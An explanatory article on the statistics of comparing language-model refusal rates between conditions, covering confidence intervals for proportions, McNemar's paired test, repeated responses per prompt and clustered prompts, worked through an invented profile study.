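# Statistical Power and Clustered Errors in Comparing Refusal Rates Between Conditions

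## What is a refusal rate, and how uncertain is one?

A refusal rate is the share of responses in which a language model, the kind of system behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, declines a request. Models refuse partly because their developers train them not to help with dangerous things. Researchers measure refusal rates to learn how cautious a model is and whether it treats some users differently from others. Treatment can differ because many assistants store facts about a user and pass them to the model with each new question.

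A profile is text of that sort (a biography, stored memories or a list of preferences) placed in the model's context, which is everything the model reads before it answers. A condition is a setting under which researchers run their test, such as "no profile" or "profile present". A request is the thing being asked for, such as how to pick a lock, and a prompt is one wording of it. A response is one reply that the model generates. Prompts and responses need separate names because models usually generate text partly at random, so the same prompt can get a refusal one time and an answer the next.

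In an invented study, researchers send a model 400 prompts without a profile and get 120 refusals, a rate of 30%. They send the same prompts with a profile in the context and get 136 refusals, or 34%. Over a million such requests, a difference of four percentage points would mean 40,000 additional refusals. If the profile describes a disabled user or a member of some religion, those refusals affect one group of people. If the requests are dangerous, the developer may welcome the increase. But the measured gap is a net difference of 16 responses, and chance alone can produce a gap of that size.

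### The vocabulary of chance

If researchers repeated their whole study many times, the refusal rate would be a little different each time. The standard error is the typical distance between the estimate and the true value across these repetitions. A 95% confidence interval is a range around the estimate, computed by a method that captures the true value in 95% of repetitions.

The p-value is the probability of seeing a gap at least as large as the one observed if the two conditions really had the same refusal rate. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05. A false positive is a significant result where no difference exists, and the 0.05 threshold produces one in about every twenty tests of this kind. Power is the probability that a test detects a difference of a stated size if it exists. A study with low power will usually miss a real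 difference, so a non-significant result from one is weak evidence that the refusal rates are the same.

People often misread p-values and confidence intervals. A p-value is calculated by assuming that the two rates are equal, so a p-value of 0.22 does not mean there is a 22% probability that they are. Similarly, the 95% in a 95% confidence interval is how often the method would produce an interval containing the true value over repeated samples, not the probability that one particular interval contains it. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review of 55 studies, found such errors widespread even among people with advanced statistical training. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) is a guide to these errors.

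These measures account only for chance, not for mistakes in labelling responses as refusals. Arawjo (2026) showed in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* that such mistakes can also create false positives when another language model does the labelling.

### The standard error of a proportion

Score each response 1 if the model refuses and 0 if it answers, and let p be the true refusal rate. A score lies 1 − p above the rate with probability p, and p below it with probability 1 − p. Its variance, the average squared distance from the rate, is therefore p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², which simplifies to p(1 − p). Variances of independent scores add, so the sum of n scores has variance np(1 − p). Dividing the sum by n to get a rate divides the variance by n², which leaves p(1 − p)/n. The standard error is the square root:

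SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

Nobody knows p, so researchers use the observed rate instead. For 120 refusals in 400 responses, the standard error is √(0.3 × 0.7 / 400) = 0.0229, or 2.3 percentage points. For a given n, the standard error is largest when the rate is 50%. Halving the standard error takes four times as many prompts.

By the central limit theorem, the average of many independent scores approximately follows a bell curve, whatever the distribution of the individual scores. On a bell curve, 95% of values lie within 1.96 standard deviations of the centre, so the usual 95% interval, called the Wald interval, is the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. For the refusal rate without a profile, this interval runs from 25.5% to 34.5%.

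Miller (2024) recommends this method for evaluations of language models in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. Like most people who have worked on the statistics of such evaluations, Miller was writing about tests that score answers as right or wrong, but the arithmetic is the same when responses are scored as refused or answered.

### These prompts, or prompts of this kind?

A standard error describes how much an estimate would vary if the study were repeated, so it depends on what the researchers imagine repeating. They could generate fresh responses to the same 400 prompts, which helps show whether the refusal rate changed on those exact prompts. They could also collect 400 new prompts of the same kind and generate responses to those, which helps show whether the rate would change on prompts of that kind.

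The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *New Report* (February 2026) draws this distinction between "benchmark accuracy", a model's performance on a fixed set of questions, and "generalized accuracy", its performance across the wider universe of similar questions. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) instead separates prediction noise, which arises because the model can give different answers to the same question, from data noise, which arises because a different set of questions could have been drawn. Prediction noise always counts, but data noise counts only when the claim extends beyond the questions tested.

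Suppose, for example, that the model refuses each of 80 sensitive prompts 90% of the time and each of the other 320 prompts 15% of the time. The overall refusal rate is 30%, and the variance of a single score is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Randomness in the responses contributes 0.12 of this variance (the average of 0.9 × 0.1 and 0.15 × 0.85, weighted by the number of prompts), and differences between prompts contribute the other 0.09. The standard error is √(0.12/400), or 1.7 points, for the refusal rate on these exact prompts, and √(0.21/400), the 2.3 points found above, for the rate on prompts of this kind.

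The binomial formula correctly estimates the uncertainty in the refusal rate for prompts of this kind, provided that each prompt is an independent draw. It overstates the uncertainty in the rate for a fixed set of prompts. NIST reports the same for the corresponding calculation on real benchmarks, where the intervals are valid for generalized accuracy (accuracy on questions like those in the benchmark) but too wide for accuracy on the benchmark itself.

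In the extreme case, a model always refuses 120 of the prompts and never refuses the other 280, so its rate on these prompts is 30% with no uncertainty. If the model is equally predictable with a profile present, the 16 extra refusals are a real difference on these 400 prompts, but they may be weak evidence about other prompts. Wang gives the example of two models that answer 50 and 52 out of 100 true-or-false questions correctly, with no randomness in their answers. A different set of 100 questions would shift each score by about five, so a lead of two is not reliable.

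One response per prompt is not enough to distinguish these cases, because it gives only a single 0 or 1 for each prompt. Separating the two parts requires several responses to each prompt. Averaging those responses shrinks the 0.12 in the example but leaves the 0.09 unchanged.

The right question depends on the claim. A company that checks the same list of prompts before every release may care only about that list. Wang thinks such cases are rare and would include data noise in most evaluations, while NIST leaves the choice to evaluators and asks only that they state it. A researcher who writes that profiles make a model more cautious is making a claim about a kind of prompt, not just the prompts tested, and needs the larger standard error. Even that standard error is optimistic, because it accounts for the chance variation in a random sample but not for a biased choice of prompts. Miller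 describes the population of prompts as "hypothetical, infinite, unseen", and researchers usually write their prompts or collect them from older data sets rather than sampling at random from everything users might ask.

### Rates near 0% and 100%

Refusal rates are often close to 0% or 100%. For example, a model may refuse almost none of a set of everyday questions and almost all of a set of requests for help with weapons. The usual interval fails at both extremes. If a model refuses 0 of 100 prompts, the estimated standard error is √(0 × 1 / 100) = 0, and the interval runs from 0% to 0%, wrongly implying certainty that the model never refuses. Similarly, if it refuses all 100, the interval runs from 100% to 100%. With 1, 2 or 3 refusals in 100, the interval includes impossible rates below zero.

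If the true refusal rate is 1%, the chance of seeing no refusals in 100 responses is 0.99 to the power of 100, or 37%. More than a third of such studies would therefore report a "95%" interval of zero width that misses the true rate.

The remedy that statisticians recommend most often is the Wilson interval, which dates from 1927. The usual interval computes the standard error at the observed rate. Wilson's method takes each candidate value θ for the true rate, computes the standard error that θ would imply, and keeps θ if the observed rate p̂ lies within 1.96 of those standard errors:

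|p̂ − θ| ≤ z √( θ(1 − θ) / n ), with z = 1.96

Squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation in θ, and its two solutions are the ends of the interval:

( p̂ + z²/2n ) / ( 1 + z²/n ) ± z / ( 1 + z²/n ) × √( p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n² )

The Wilson interval is centred slightly closer to 50% than the observed rate, and the extra term under the root keeps its width above zero. With no refusals, the upper limit reduces to z²/(n + z²), which for 100 responses is 3.84/103.84, or 3.7%. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026), a benchmark of the advice that language models give, reports a Wilson upper limit of 5.6% for a count of 0 in 65. Away from the extremes, the correction is small. In an example from *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026), a model finds 264 of 300 items, and the usual interval of 84.3% to 91.7% becomes 83.8% to 91.2%.

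The exact interval of Clopper and Pearson (1934) uses the binomial distribution directly instead of approximating it with a bell curve. It contains every rate that a two-sided binomial test would not reject given the observed count. Its coverage, the share of repetitions in which the interval contains the true value, is at least 95% whatever the true rate is. Coverage is often well above 95%, so the intervals tend to be wide. For zero refusals in n answers, the upper end is the rate θ at which the probability of seeing no refusals is 2.5%, that is (1 − θ)ⁿ = 0.025.

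If none of n responses is a refusal, the one-sided 95% upper limit on the true refusal rate θ is the solution of (1 − θ)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − θ) ≈ −3.0. For small θ, ln(1 − θ) is close to −θ, so the limit is about 3/n. This is called the "rule of three". The upper limit is about 1% for zero refusals in 300 responses and about 3% for zero in 100.

A Bayesian interval starts from a prior, a distribution that describes how plausible each rate is before the data are collected. If the prior treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally plausible, then after k refusals in n responses the plausibility of each rate follows a Beta distribution with parameters 1 + k and 1 + n − k. Cutting 2.5% of the probability from each end of this distribution leaves the 95% credible interval. A reader who accepts the prior can say that the true rate lies in this interval with 95% probability.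 The choice of prior matters most when there are no refusals. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) describes a common alternative, the Jeffreys prior, which adds one half to each count instead of one. For 0 refusals in 100 responses, this lowers the upper limit from 3.6% to 2.5%.

| Method | 120 refusals in 400 | 0 refusals in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Usual (Wald) | 25.5% to 34.5% | 0% to 0% |
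| Wilson | 25.7% to 34.7% | 0% to 3.7% |
| Exact (Clopper–Pearson) | 25.5% to 34.8% | 0% to 3.6% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 25.7% to 34.7% | 0.03% to 3.6% |

For 120 refusals in 400, the choice of interval method hardly matters. For small samples, according to *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events* (2021), an influential 2001 comparison by Brown and colleagues favoured the Wilson or Jeffreys interval. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (2012) found that, with samples of 20 and averaged over all possible true rates, the usual 95% interval contained the true rate only 85.1% of the time, compared with 95.3% for the Wilson interval. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) proposes Wilson intervals for the success rates of AI agents, which may be based on only a few runs of a task.

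### The dispute over the central limit theorem

Researchers began to disagree openly in 2025 about how large a sample must be before the usual interval is safe. In *Position*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) used a simulation to argue against relying on the central limit theorem when a language model evaluation has fewer than a few hundred data points. They drew 100 values for a model's true accuracy uniformly between 0 and 1. For each value, they generated 200 artificial sets of right and wrong answers at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), or 80,000 data sets in total. They then computed intervals for every data set by several methods, at 100 confidence levels between 80% and 99.5%, and counted how often the intervals contained the true accuracy.

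Even with 100 questions, the usual 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, and less often with fewer questions. Intervals from the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the observed data, also contained it too rarely. Wilson intervals and Bayesian intervals with a uniform prior contained it close to 95% of the time at every sample size. The exact interval was too wide. Bowyer and colleagues also plotted intervals for real models on a 20-question benchmark on using software tools, where some of the usual intervals had zero width and others extended above 100%.

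The simulation averaged over all possible accuracies, including many extreme ones, where the usual interval is at its worst. Bowyer and colleagues saw much the same pattern when they fixed the true accuracy at 50%, 80% and 95%, which suggests that the problem also applies to a rate like 30%. When the uniform prior was a poor match for the accuracies that generated the data, their Bayesian intervals were too wide, but this problem faded fairly quickly as the data grew.

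Bowyer and colleagues dispute Miller's first recommendation, which is to compute standard errors from the central limit theorem. Miller recommends this when the number of questions is large, as it is in most of his examples, which have 5,000, 2,500 and 164 questions. Bowyer and colleagues accept the theorem for benchmarks with thousands of questions, but they decline to name a sample size at which it becomes safe. They argue that it is hard to tell in advance whether a given number is large enough, and that the better intervals take only a line or two of code and perform no worse in large samples.

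For a single refusal rate, Bowyer and colleagues have the stronger case. Arawjo, who ran separate simulations with samples of 15 to 100, also favours the Wilson interval for a single rate and warns against the bootstrap at these sizes. Miller's approach has the advantage of covering more cases, because the same few formulas extend to grouped questions, paired comparisons and scores between 0 and 1, where Wilson's formula does not apply. Bowyer and colleagues handle grouped and paired data with purpose-built Bayesian models, but Arawjo found an older non-Bayesian interval more dependable on paired data. With 400 prompts and a rate near 30%, the choice of method makes no practical difference, as the table shows. It matters when researchers split the 400 prompts into topics of 20 or 30 each, or report how often a model refuses harmless questions.

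### Comparing two rates as independent groups

The simplest way to compare the two conditions is to treat them as independent samples. The variance of the difference is then the sum of the two variances, so its standard error is √(SE₁² + SE₂²). The refusal rate has a standard error of 2.29 points without a profile and 2.37 points with one, which gives √(2.29² + 2.37²) = 3.30 points for the difference. The 95% interval is 4 ± 1.96 × 3.30, or about −2.5 to 10.5 points. The difference is 4/3.30 = 1.21 standard errors from zero, and the two-sided p-value is about 0.22. If the profile had no effect, about 22% of studies like this one would still find a difference of four points or more in either direction by chance.

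That is not evidence that the profile is harmless, because the interval includes both a small fall in refusals and a rise of ten points, which would be serious for the people concerned. With 400 responses per condition and rates around 30%, an observed gap must reach about 6.5 points to be significant on this test. If the true difference is exactly four points, the test has only about a 23% chance of detecting it, so a non-significant result was likely from the start. Smaller benchmarks need larger gaps. Wang finds that on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models near 50% accuracy must differ by about 11 points.

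Checking whether the two separate intervals overlap is a poor substitute for this calculation, though readers often do it. The intervals here, 25.5% to 34.5% and 29.4% to 38.6%, do overlap. But if the model had refused 148 prompts with the profile, or 37%, the second interval would run from 32.3% to 41.7% and still overlap the first, even though the p-value would be about 0.04. This happens because comparing intervals by eye in effect adds the two standard errors, and their sum is larger than the standard error of the difference.

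Better methods for small samples also exist for the difference between two rates. Newcombe's interval, which is built from the Wilson limits of the two rates, gives −2.5 to 10.4 points for the invented study, practically the same answer as before. Bowyer and colleagues prefer to draw many pairs of rates from the two Beta distributions and look at the differences within the pairs. Their method also gives the probability that the refusal rate is higher with the profile, about 89%. That figure deserves some suspicion, because the method assumes independent uniform priors, under which the two rates differ by 33 points on average before any data are seen. Someone who expected a profile to change the rate by a few points at most would end up less sure that the rate is higher with it.

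Treating the conditions as independent groups is correct when they used different prompts, and it is the only option for a reader who has only the two published rates. In the invented study, however, both conditions used the same 400 prompts. A prompt that tends to provoke refusals does so with or without a profile. The calculation above counts that shared tendency as noise in both rates, whereas comparing the conditions prompt by prompt would cancel much of it.

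## What is gained by sending the same prompts under both conditions?

Each prompt in the invented study has a pair of outcomes, one without the profile and one with it. A two-by-two table counts the four possible pairs:

| | Refused with profile | Answered with profile | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Refused without profile** | 100 | 20 | 120 |
| **Answered without profile** | 36 | 244 | 280 |
| **Total** | 136 | 264 | 400 |

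The unpaired comparison used only the totals. The inner cells also show how often the model changed its behaviour on the same prompt. It refused 100 prompts under both conditions and answered 244 under both. These 344 prompts are concordant pairs. The other 56 are discordant pairs, of which the model refused 20 only without the profile and 36 only with it.

Let a be the number of prompts that the model refused under both conditions, b the number it refused only without the profile, c the number it refused only with the profile, and d the number it answered under both. Out of n prompts, the refusal rate is (a + b)/n without the profile and (a + c)/n with it. Subtracting the first rate from the second removes a and leaves (c − b)/n, which is 16/400, or four percentage points. Only the discordant pairs, counted by b and c, therefore provide evidence about whether the rates differ. The concordant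 pairs still affect the size of the difference because they count toward n. If the same 56 discordant pairs came from 4,000 prompts, the difference would be 0.4 percentage points, but the evidence that it is not zero would be just as strong.

### McNemar's test

McNemar (1947), in *Note on the sampling error of the difference between correlated proportions*, published the standard test for such a table. If the two true refusal rates are equal, a discordant pair is as likely to go in one direction as in the other. The count c then behaves like the number of heads in b + c tosses of a fair coin, which has mean (b + c)/2 and variance (b + c)/4. Dividing the distance between c and its mean by the standard deviation gives

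z = ( c − (b + c)/2 ) / √( (b + c)/4 ) = (c − b) / √(b + c)

With enough discordant pairs, z approximately follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Many papers report its square, (c − b)²/(b + c), and compare it with a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom, which gives the same p-value. In the invented study, chi-square is 16²/56 = 4.57, z is 2.14 and the p-value is about 0.03, compared with 0.22 from the unpaired test on the same 800 responses.

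The bell curve only approximates the coin-tossing probabilities, which the exact version of the test adds up directly. The chance of 20 or fewer heads in 56 tosses is 0.022, and doubling it to cover both directions gives a p-value of 0.044. The mid-p version subtracts the probability of the observed split, 0.011, from that p-value, which leaves 0.033. The continuity-corrected version keeps the bell curve but reduces the gap between b and c by one before dividing, so z is 15/√56 = 2.00 and the p-value is 0.045.

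These versions can disagree about significance, as they do in an example from *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013). Of 161 cancer patients, 65 showed a complete response before an additional treatment and 75 after it; 16 patients improved and 6 worsened.

| Version | Invented study (36 against 20) | Cancer patients (16 against 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Bell curve (asymptotic) | 0.033 | 0.033 |
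| Mid-p | 0.033 | 0.035 |
| Exact | 0.044 | 0.053 |
| Continuity-corrected | 0.045 | 0.055 |

The exact version guarantees a false positive rate of at most 5%, but the true rate is usually well below that, because a small number of discordant pairs can split in only a few ways. With ten discordant pairs, a 9 to 1 split has an exact p-value of 0.021 and an 8 to 2 split has one of 0.109. No split falls in between, so a test at the 5% level produces false positives only 2.1% of the time, and it has less power than it would if that rate were 5%.

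Fagerland and colleagues calculated false positive rates for 9,595 combinations of sample size (10 to 100 pairs), underlying rate and strength of association. The exact version averaged 2.0% and the continuity-corrected version 1.9%. The bell-curve version exceeded 5% in 29% of the combinations, but never went above 5.4%. The mid-p version averaged 3.5% and never exceeded 5%. They recommend the mid-p version in any situation, accept the bell-curve version when slightly exceeding 5% is tolerable, and advise against the exact and continuity-corrected versions.

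That advice suits most refusal studies. With 56 discordant pairs, the bell-curve and mid-p versions agree, so either will do. With very few discordant pairs, which are likely when a model answers almost everything, the mid-p version is safer. If only four prompts change, all in the same direction, the bell-curve version gives a significant p-value of 0.046, while the mid-p version gives 0.063 and the exact version 0.125. The exact version may still be the better choice when a guaranteed limit on false positives matters more than power, because the mid-p version's good record comes from testing many cases, not from a proof. There is little reason to use the continuity correction, since it only approximates the exact version, which any computer can now calculate.

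The versions can still disagree in large studies. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, simulated studies with 500 pairs and found that all these versions had false positive rates within about one percentage point of the intended 5%, while the exact and continuity-corrected versions had about three points less power. But in a real comparison of two models on 10,042 questions, where the gap was 0.46 points, Kotawala found a p-value of 0.049 with the bell-curve version and 0.054 with the exact one. Researchers should choose the version before seeing the data so that they can't pick the answer they prefer.

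### An interval for the paired difference

A p-value of 0.03 does not tell a reader whether the profile raises the refusal rate by half a point or by seven. An interval does. Score each prompt +1 if the model refuses it only with the profile, −1 if it refuses it only without the profile, and 0 otherwise. The average score is (c − b)/n, the observed difference. The average squared score is (b + c)/n, so the variance of the scores is (b + c)/n − ((c − b)/n)². Dividing by n and taking the square root gives

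SE = (1/n) √( b + c − (c − b)²/n )

In the invented study, the standard error is √(56 − 0.64)/400, or 1.86 percentage points. The 95% interval is 4 ± 1.96 × 1.86, or about 0.4 to 7.6 points. It narrowly excludes zero, which agrees with the test. The profile could be adding anywhere from about 4 to 76 refusals per thousand requests.

This simple interval has the same weaknesses as the usual interval for a single rate. Newcombe (1998), in *Improved Confidence Intervals for the Difference Between Binomial Proportions*, calculated the coverage of ten methods at 9,100 combinations of sample size (10 to 100 pairs) and true rates. The simple 95% interval contained the true difference only 85% of the time on average, and it has zero width when there are no discordant pairs.

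An alternative that Newcombe found to perform well needs no special software. It combines the Wilson limits of the two refusal rates, adjusting for the correlation φ between the conditions. Let p₁ be the observed rate without the profile, with Wilson limits L₁ and U₁, and p₂ the observed rate with the profile, with limits L₂ and U₂. The limits for the difference are

lower = (p₂ − p₁) − √( (p₂ − L₂)² − 2φ(p₂ − L₂)(U₁ − p₁) + (U₁ − p₁)² )

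upper = (p₂ − p₁) + √( (U₂ − p₂)² − 2φ(U₂ − p₂)(p₁ − L₁) + (p₁ − L₁)² )

The correlation of the 0-or-1 scores is φ = (ad − bc) / √( (a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d) ). In Newcombe's preferred version, the researcher subtracts n/2 from a positive numerator, stopping at zero, before calculating φ. The resulting 95% intervals contained the true difference 97% of the time on average and at least 90% of the time at every combination tried. Setting φ to zero gives the corresponding interval for independent groups, which ran from −2.5 to 10.4 points for the invented study. With the paired data, φ is 0.68 and the interval runs from 0.3 to 7.7 points, almost the same as the simple interval. The two methods give different results in small samples. If a model answers all of 54 prompts under both conditions, the simple interval is 0 to 0, while Newcombe's runs from −6.6 to 6.6 points.

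### Why the correlation matters

Pairing reduced the standard error of the difference from 3.30 points to 1.86 without a single additional response. Miller gives the relation between the paired and unpaired results:

SE² = SE₁² + SE₂² − 2ρ × SE₁ × SE₂

Here SE₁ and SE₂ are the standard errors of the two rates, and ρ is the correlation between a prompt's scores in the two conditions, the same quantity as φ. If refusals under the two conditions were independent, ρ would be zero and the formula would reduce to the unpaired one. In practice ρ is positive, because the same prompts tend to provoke refusals under both conditions.

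The gain depends on how many prompts the model refuses under one condition but not the other, as well as on the two refusal rates. The next table varies that number while keeping refusals fixed at 120 of 400 prompts without the profile and 136 with it.

| Refused only with profile | Refused only without | Correlation | Standard error (points) | 95% interval (points) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
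| 16 | 0 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 2.1 to 5.9 | 0.00006 |
| 36 | 20 | 0.68 | 1.86 | 0.4 to 7.6 | 0.03 |
| 95 | 79 | 0.00 | 3.29 | −2.5 to 10.5 | 0.22 |

The bottom row reproduces the unpaired result. A paper that reports only 30% and 34% could describe any of these studies, so readers also need the discordant counts. Hirji and Fagerland (2011), in *Calculating unreported confidence intervals for paired data*, showed that a reader can often recover the missing counts if the paper reports a p-value from the paired test. For example, a p-value of 0.0325 corresponds to z = 2.14. Since z is the gap of 16 divided by the square root of the number of discordant pairs, there are (16/2.14)², or 56, discordant pairs. A gap of 16 splits them into 36 and 20.

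When the two rates are similar, pairing multiplies the variance of the difference by about 1 − ρ. An unpaired study therefore needs about 1/(1 − ρ) times as many prompts per condition for the same precision. With a correlation of 0.68 the factor is 3.1, so the 400 pairs give the same precision as about 1,260 separate prompts in each condition. Kotawala calculated the factor for 40 comparisons among five open-weight models on four public benchmarks and found a median of 2.15, with a range from 1.33 to 5.39. Kotawala attributes the unpaired formula to Miller, but Miller's own sample-size formula assumes pairing. A single model may well respond more consistently with and without a profile than two different models do, but that depends on how strongly the profile affects it.

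If some of the 400 prompts are rewordings of the same request, they are not independent of each other even when paired across conditions, so the paired test needs a correction too.

### Several responses to each prompt

Because responses are partly random, some of the 56 discordant pairs may have nothing to do with the profile. A researcher can estimate how many by running the no-profile condition twice and counting the prompts on which the two runs disagree.

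Collecting several responses to each prompt in each condition reduces this noise. For each prompt, the researcher subtracts the refusal rate without the profile from the refusal rate with it. If the model refuses a prompt in two of five responses without the profile and four of five with it, that prompt's difference is 0.4. The estimated effect is the average of the 400 differences, and its standard error is their standard deviation divided by √400. Dividing the average by the standard error gives z, as before. With one response per prompt in each condition, every difference is −1, 0 or 1, and the calculation reduces to the one for the two-by-two table.

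The number under the square root is the number of prompts, not the number of responses. It would be wrong to match the first response without the profile to the first with it, the second to the second and so on, and then run McNemar's test on 2,000 pairs. Five responses to one prompt all depend on what makes that prompt likely or unlikely to be refused, and on how the profile changes that likelihood. Miller warns against pooling repeated answers this way because it violates the assumption of independent draws.

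How much the extra responses help depends on where the variance comes from. Miller works through a simple case for a single rate. Suppose x, the probability that the model gets a question right (or here, refuses a prompt), is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across prompts. The variance of x across prompts is then 1/12. The variance of a single response to a given prompt is x(1 − x), which averages 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6 across prompts. The total variance of a score is the sum, 1/12 + 1/6 = 1/4.

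Averaging K responses to each prompt divides only the within-prompt variance of 1/6 by K. The total variance becomes (1 + 2/K)/3 of its value with one response. Two responses per prompt cut it by a third, four by half and six by five-ninths. No number of responses can cut it by more than two-thirds, because the variance of 1/12 between prompts remains. Six responses per prompt shrink the standard error by a third, while six times as many prompts with one response each would shrink it by 59%. For a fixed number of responses, adding new prompts is therefore better if the researcher can get them, but repeated responses are useful when good prompts are scarce.

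In a paired comparison, the same split applies to the difference:

variance of the estimated difference = ( ω² + (σ₁² + σ₂²)/K ) / n

Here σ₁² and σ₂² are the average response variances, x(1 − x), without and with the profile, and ω² is the variance across prompts in the profile's true effect. ω² is zero if the profile raises the probability of refusal by exactly four points on every prompt, however much the prompts differ, and large if the profile makes the model more cautious about some prompts and less cautious about others. Pairing removes the variance that arises because some prompts are more likely to be refused than others, but it does not remove ω².

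In the invented study, the variance of the 400 differences was 55.36/400, or 0.138. Suppose that repeated responses put the response variance at 0.05 in each condition, or 0.10 together, which leaves 0.038 for ω². Two runs without the profile would then disagree on about 2 × 0.05 × 400 = 40 prompts, so many of the 56 changes in behaviour would be random. Researchers should not take a single discordant pair as proof that the profile mattered for that prompt. The standard errors, in percentage points, would be:

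| Responses per prompt and condition | For prompts of this kind | For these 400 prompts only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| Unlimited | 1.0 | 0 |

Collecting more responses per prompt can reduce the uncertainty about these exact prompts as far as the budget allows, but beyond about five responses it does little to reduce the uncertainty about prompts of this kind in general. McNemar's test on 2,000 matched pairs would have given a standard error of 0.8 points instead of 1.2.

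Miller also gives a paired example with 198 questions, evenly spread difficulty and a correlation of 0.5 between two models' true probabilities. Going from one response per question to ten reduces the smallest difference that the study would detect 80% of the time from 13.2 to 7.5 points. These figures are slightly off because Miller sets ω² to 1/9, while a correlation of 0.5 gives 1/12 + 1/12 − 2 × 1/24 = 1/12. With the correct value, the smallest detectable difference falls from 12.9 to 6.8 points, so the extra responses help slightly more than in the published example.

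### Why temperature zero does not solve the problem

Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses each next token (a word or part of a word). At temperature zero, the model always chooses the most probable token. Many researchers use temperature zero so that each prompt always gets the same response. This removes the variance between responses to the same prompt, but Miller shows that it can increase the variance between prompts.

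Suppose again that the probability of refusal is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across prompts, and that a single token determines whether the model refuses. At temperature zero, the model always refuses the prompts whose probability was above 50% and never refuses the others, so the variance between prompts rises from 1/12 to 1/4. The total variance for one response per prompt is 1/4 either way, but at temperature zero all of it is between prompts, so repeated responses cannot reduce it.

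Setting the temperature to zero can also shift the rate itself. In another of Miller's examples, the probabilities are spread evenly from one-third to 1, with an average of 67%. Rounding each to 0 or 1 changes the average to 75%. In a comparison between conditions, a profile that raises the probability of refusal from 20% to 40% on some prompt would have no visible effect at temperature zero, while one that raises it from 45% to 55% would turn an answer into a refusal every time. Neither result describes what happens to users who use the model at a higher temperature. Miller advises against changing the temperature to reduce variance, unless the study is about the model at the new temperature.

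Researchers can remove the response variance without distorting anything by reading the probabilities that the model assigns to its possible next tokens. If the first token determines the outcome, its probability is the prompt's x, and no sampling is needed. This works for multiple-choice tests, but refusals are usually whole sentences, sometimes after long reasoning, so researchers who study them generally have to collect several responses.

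### How large is each part in practice?

Miller's examples use invented distributions, but Wang measured the two parts of the variance on real benchmarks in a December 2025 paper, since revised. The data are millions of scored answers to individual questions, including tests of mathematics and programming, and cover more than 100,000 pairs of models. On one mathematics benchmark, MATH500, each model answered each question about 1,000 times. Wang calculated the variance of the paired difference for every pair of models and, where the models had answered each question several times, split it into data noise (the ω² above) and prediction noise (the response variance).

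The variance of the averaged differences still contains 1/K of the response variance, so the researcher has to subtract that share to estimate ω². This correction matters most when K is small. In a test on MATH500 with five answers per question, Wang found that skipping it put the estimate off by about 70%, even with 2,000 questions. Adding questions does not remove the error, because it has the same direction on every question.

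Wang's main finding is that prediction noise usually exceeds data noise in paired comparisons. On MATH500, the standard error from data noise was typically less than half of that from prediction noise. It was about a sixth in a comparison of two training runs that started from the same model and were tested on 500 software-repair tasks. Averaging is therefore very effective. In the software-repair comparison, averaging over five successive versions of each model raised the z of the paired difference to 3.5, from 1.7 with one answer per task. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, an unpaired comparison needs a gap of 11 points. Wang estimates that pairing alone lowers this to 8 points and that pairing with averaging lowers it to between 2 and 4.

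Wang found that, with one answer per question, the standard error of a paired difference was usually close to the standard error of a single model's score. This amounts to a correlation of about one half between the two models' scores. For a refusal rate of 30% on 400 prompts, this rule would give a standard error of 2.3 points, compared with 1.86 in the invented study. Readers can use the rule as a rough check on published comparisons that omit the discordant counts, but only if refusals behave like the scores Wang studied.

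Wang also reports exceptions. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about computer programs, prediction noise dominated at a temperature of 0.8 and data noise dominated at 0.2, while the total stayed about the same, as Miller's argument about temperature implies. A drawback of averaging is that, with enough responses, a difference becomes statistically significant even if it is too small to matter. Wang gives the example of two models with true accuracies of 60% and 61% on every question. One answer to each of 100 questions would not distinguish them, but enough repeated answers would.

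Wang's data all come from tests that score answers as right or wrong, and the analysis does not correct for related questions. It also compares pairs of models, whereas a study of profiles compares one model with itself. It is therefore unclear whether the main finding holds for refusals. If a model refuses some requests almost every time and answers the rest almost every time, its responses to each prompt vary little, so collecting more of them adds little precision. If many of the prompts are borderline, the model may refuse them only some of the time, and extra responses could help as much as they did on Wang's benchmarks. Researchers can check this before the main study by sending a sample of their prompts ten times under each condition and estimating how much of the variance comes from differences between prompts and how much from differences between responses to the same prompt.

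## What changes when prompts come in related groups?

The paired test treats each of the 400 prompts as an independent draw. That is wrong in many refusal tests, because researchers write a smaller number of requests and word each one in several ways. Suppose the prompts in the invented study are 100 requests in four wordings each. If a profile makes the model refuse one wording of a question about picking locks, it will probably make the model refuse some of the other three too. The four results therefore provide less information than four independent results would.

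### Choosing the independent unit

A cluster is a group of observations that tend to resemble each other. Paraphrases of one request form a cluster, and so do prompts built from one template, such as "Write a joke about ___" with twenty different words in the gap. A profile may have similar effects on refusal rates for prompts from the same hazard category, such as weapons or fraud. Several responses to the same prompt also form a cluster if a researcher enters each response as a separate observation.

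These groups are often nested, with responses inside prompts, prompts inside requests, and requests inside categories. The independent unit is whatever the researchers would sample again if they repeated the study. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), a summary of Miller's paper, recommends clustering on the unit of randomization, which in a reading test is the passage, not the question. If a team collected 100 requests and reworded each one, it would repeat the study by collecting 100 new requests, so its unit is the request. Clustering by request also accounts for repeated responses to the same prompt, because they all belong to the same request.

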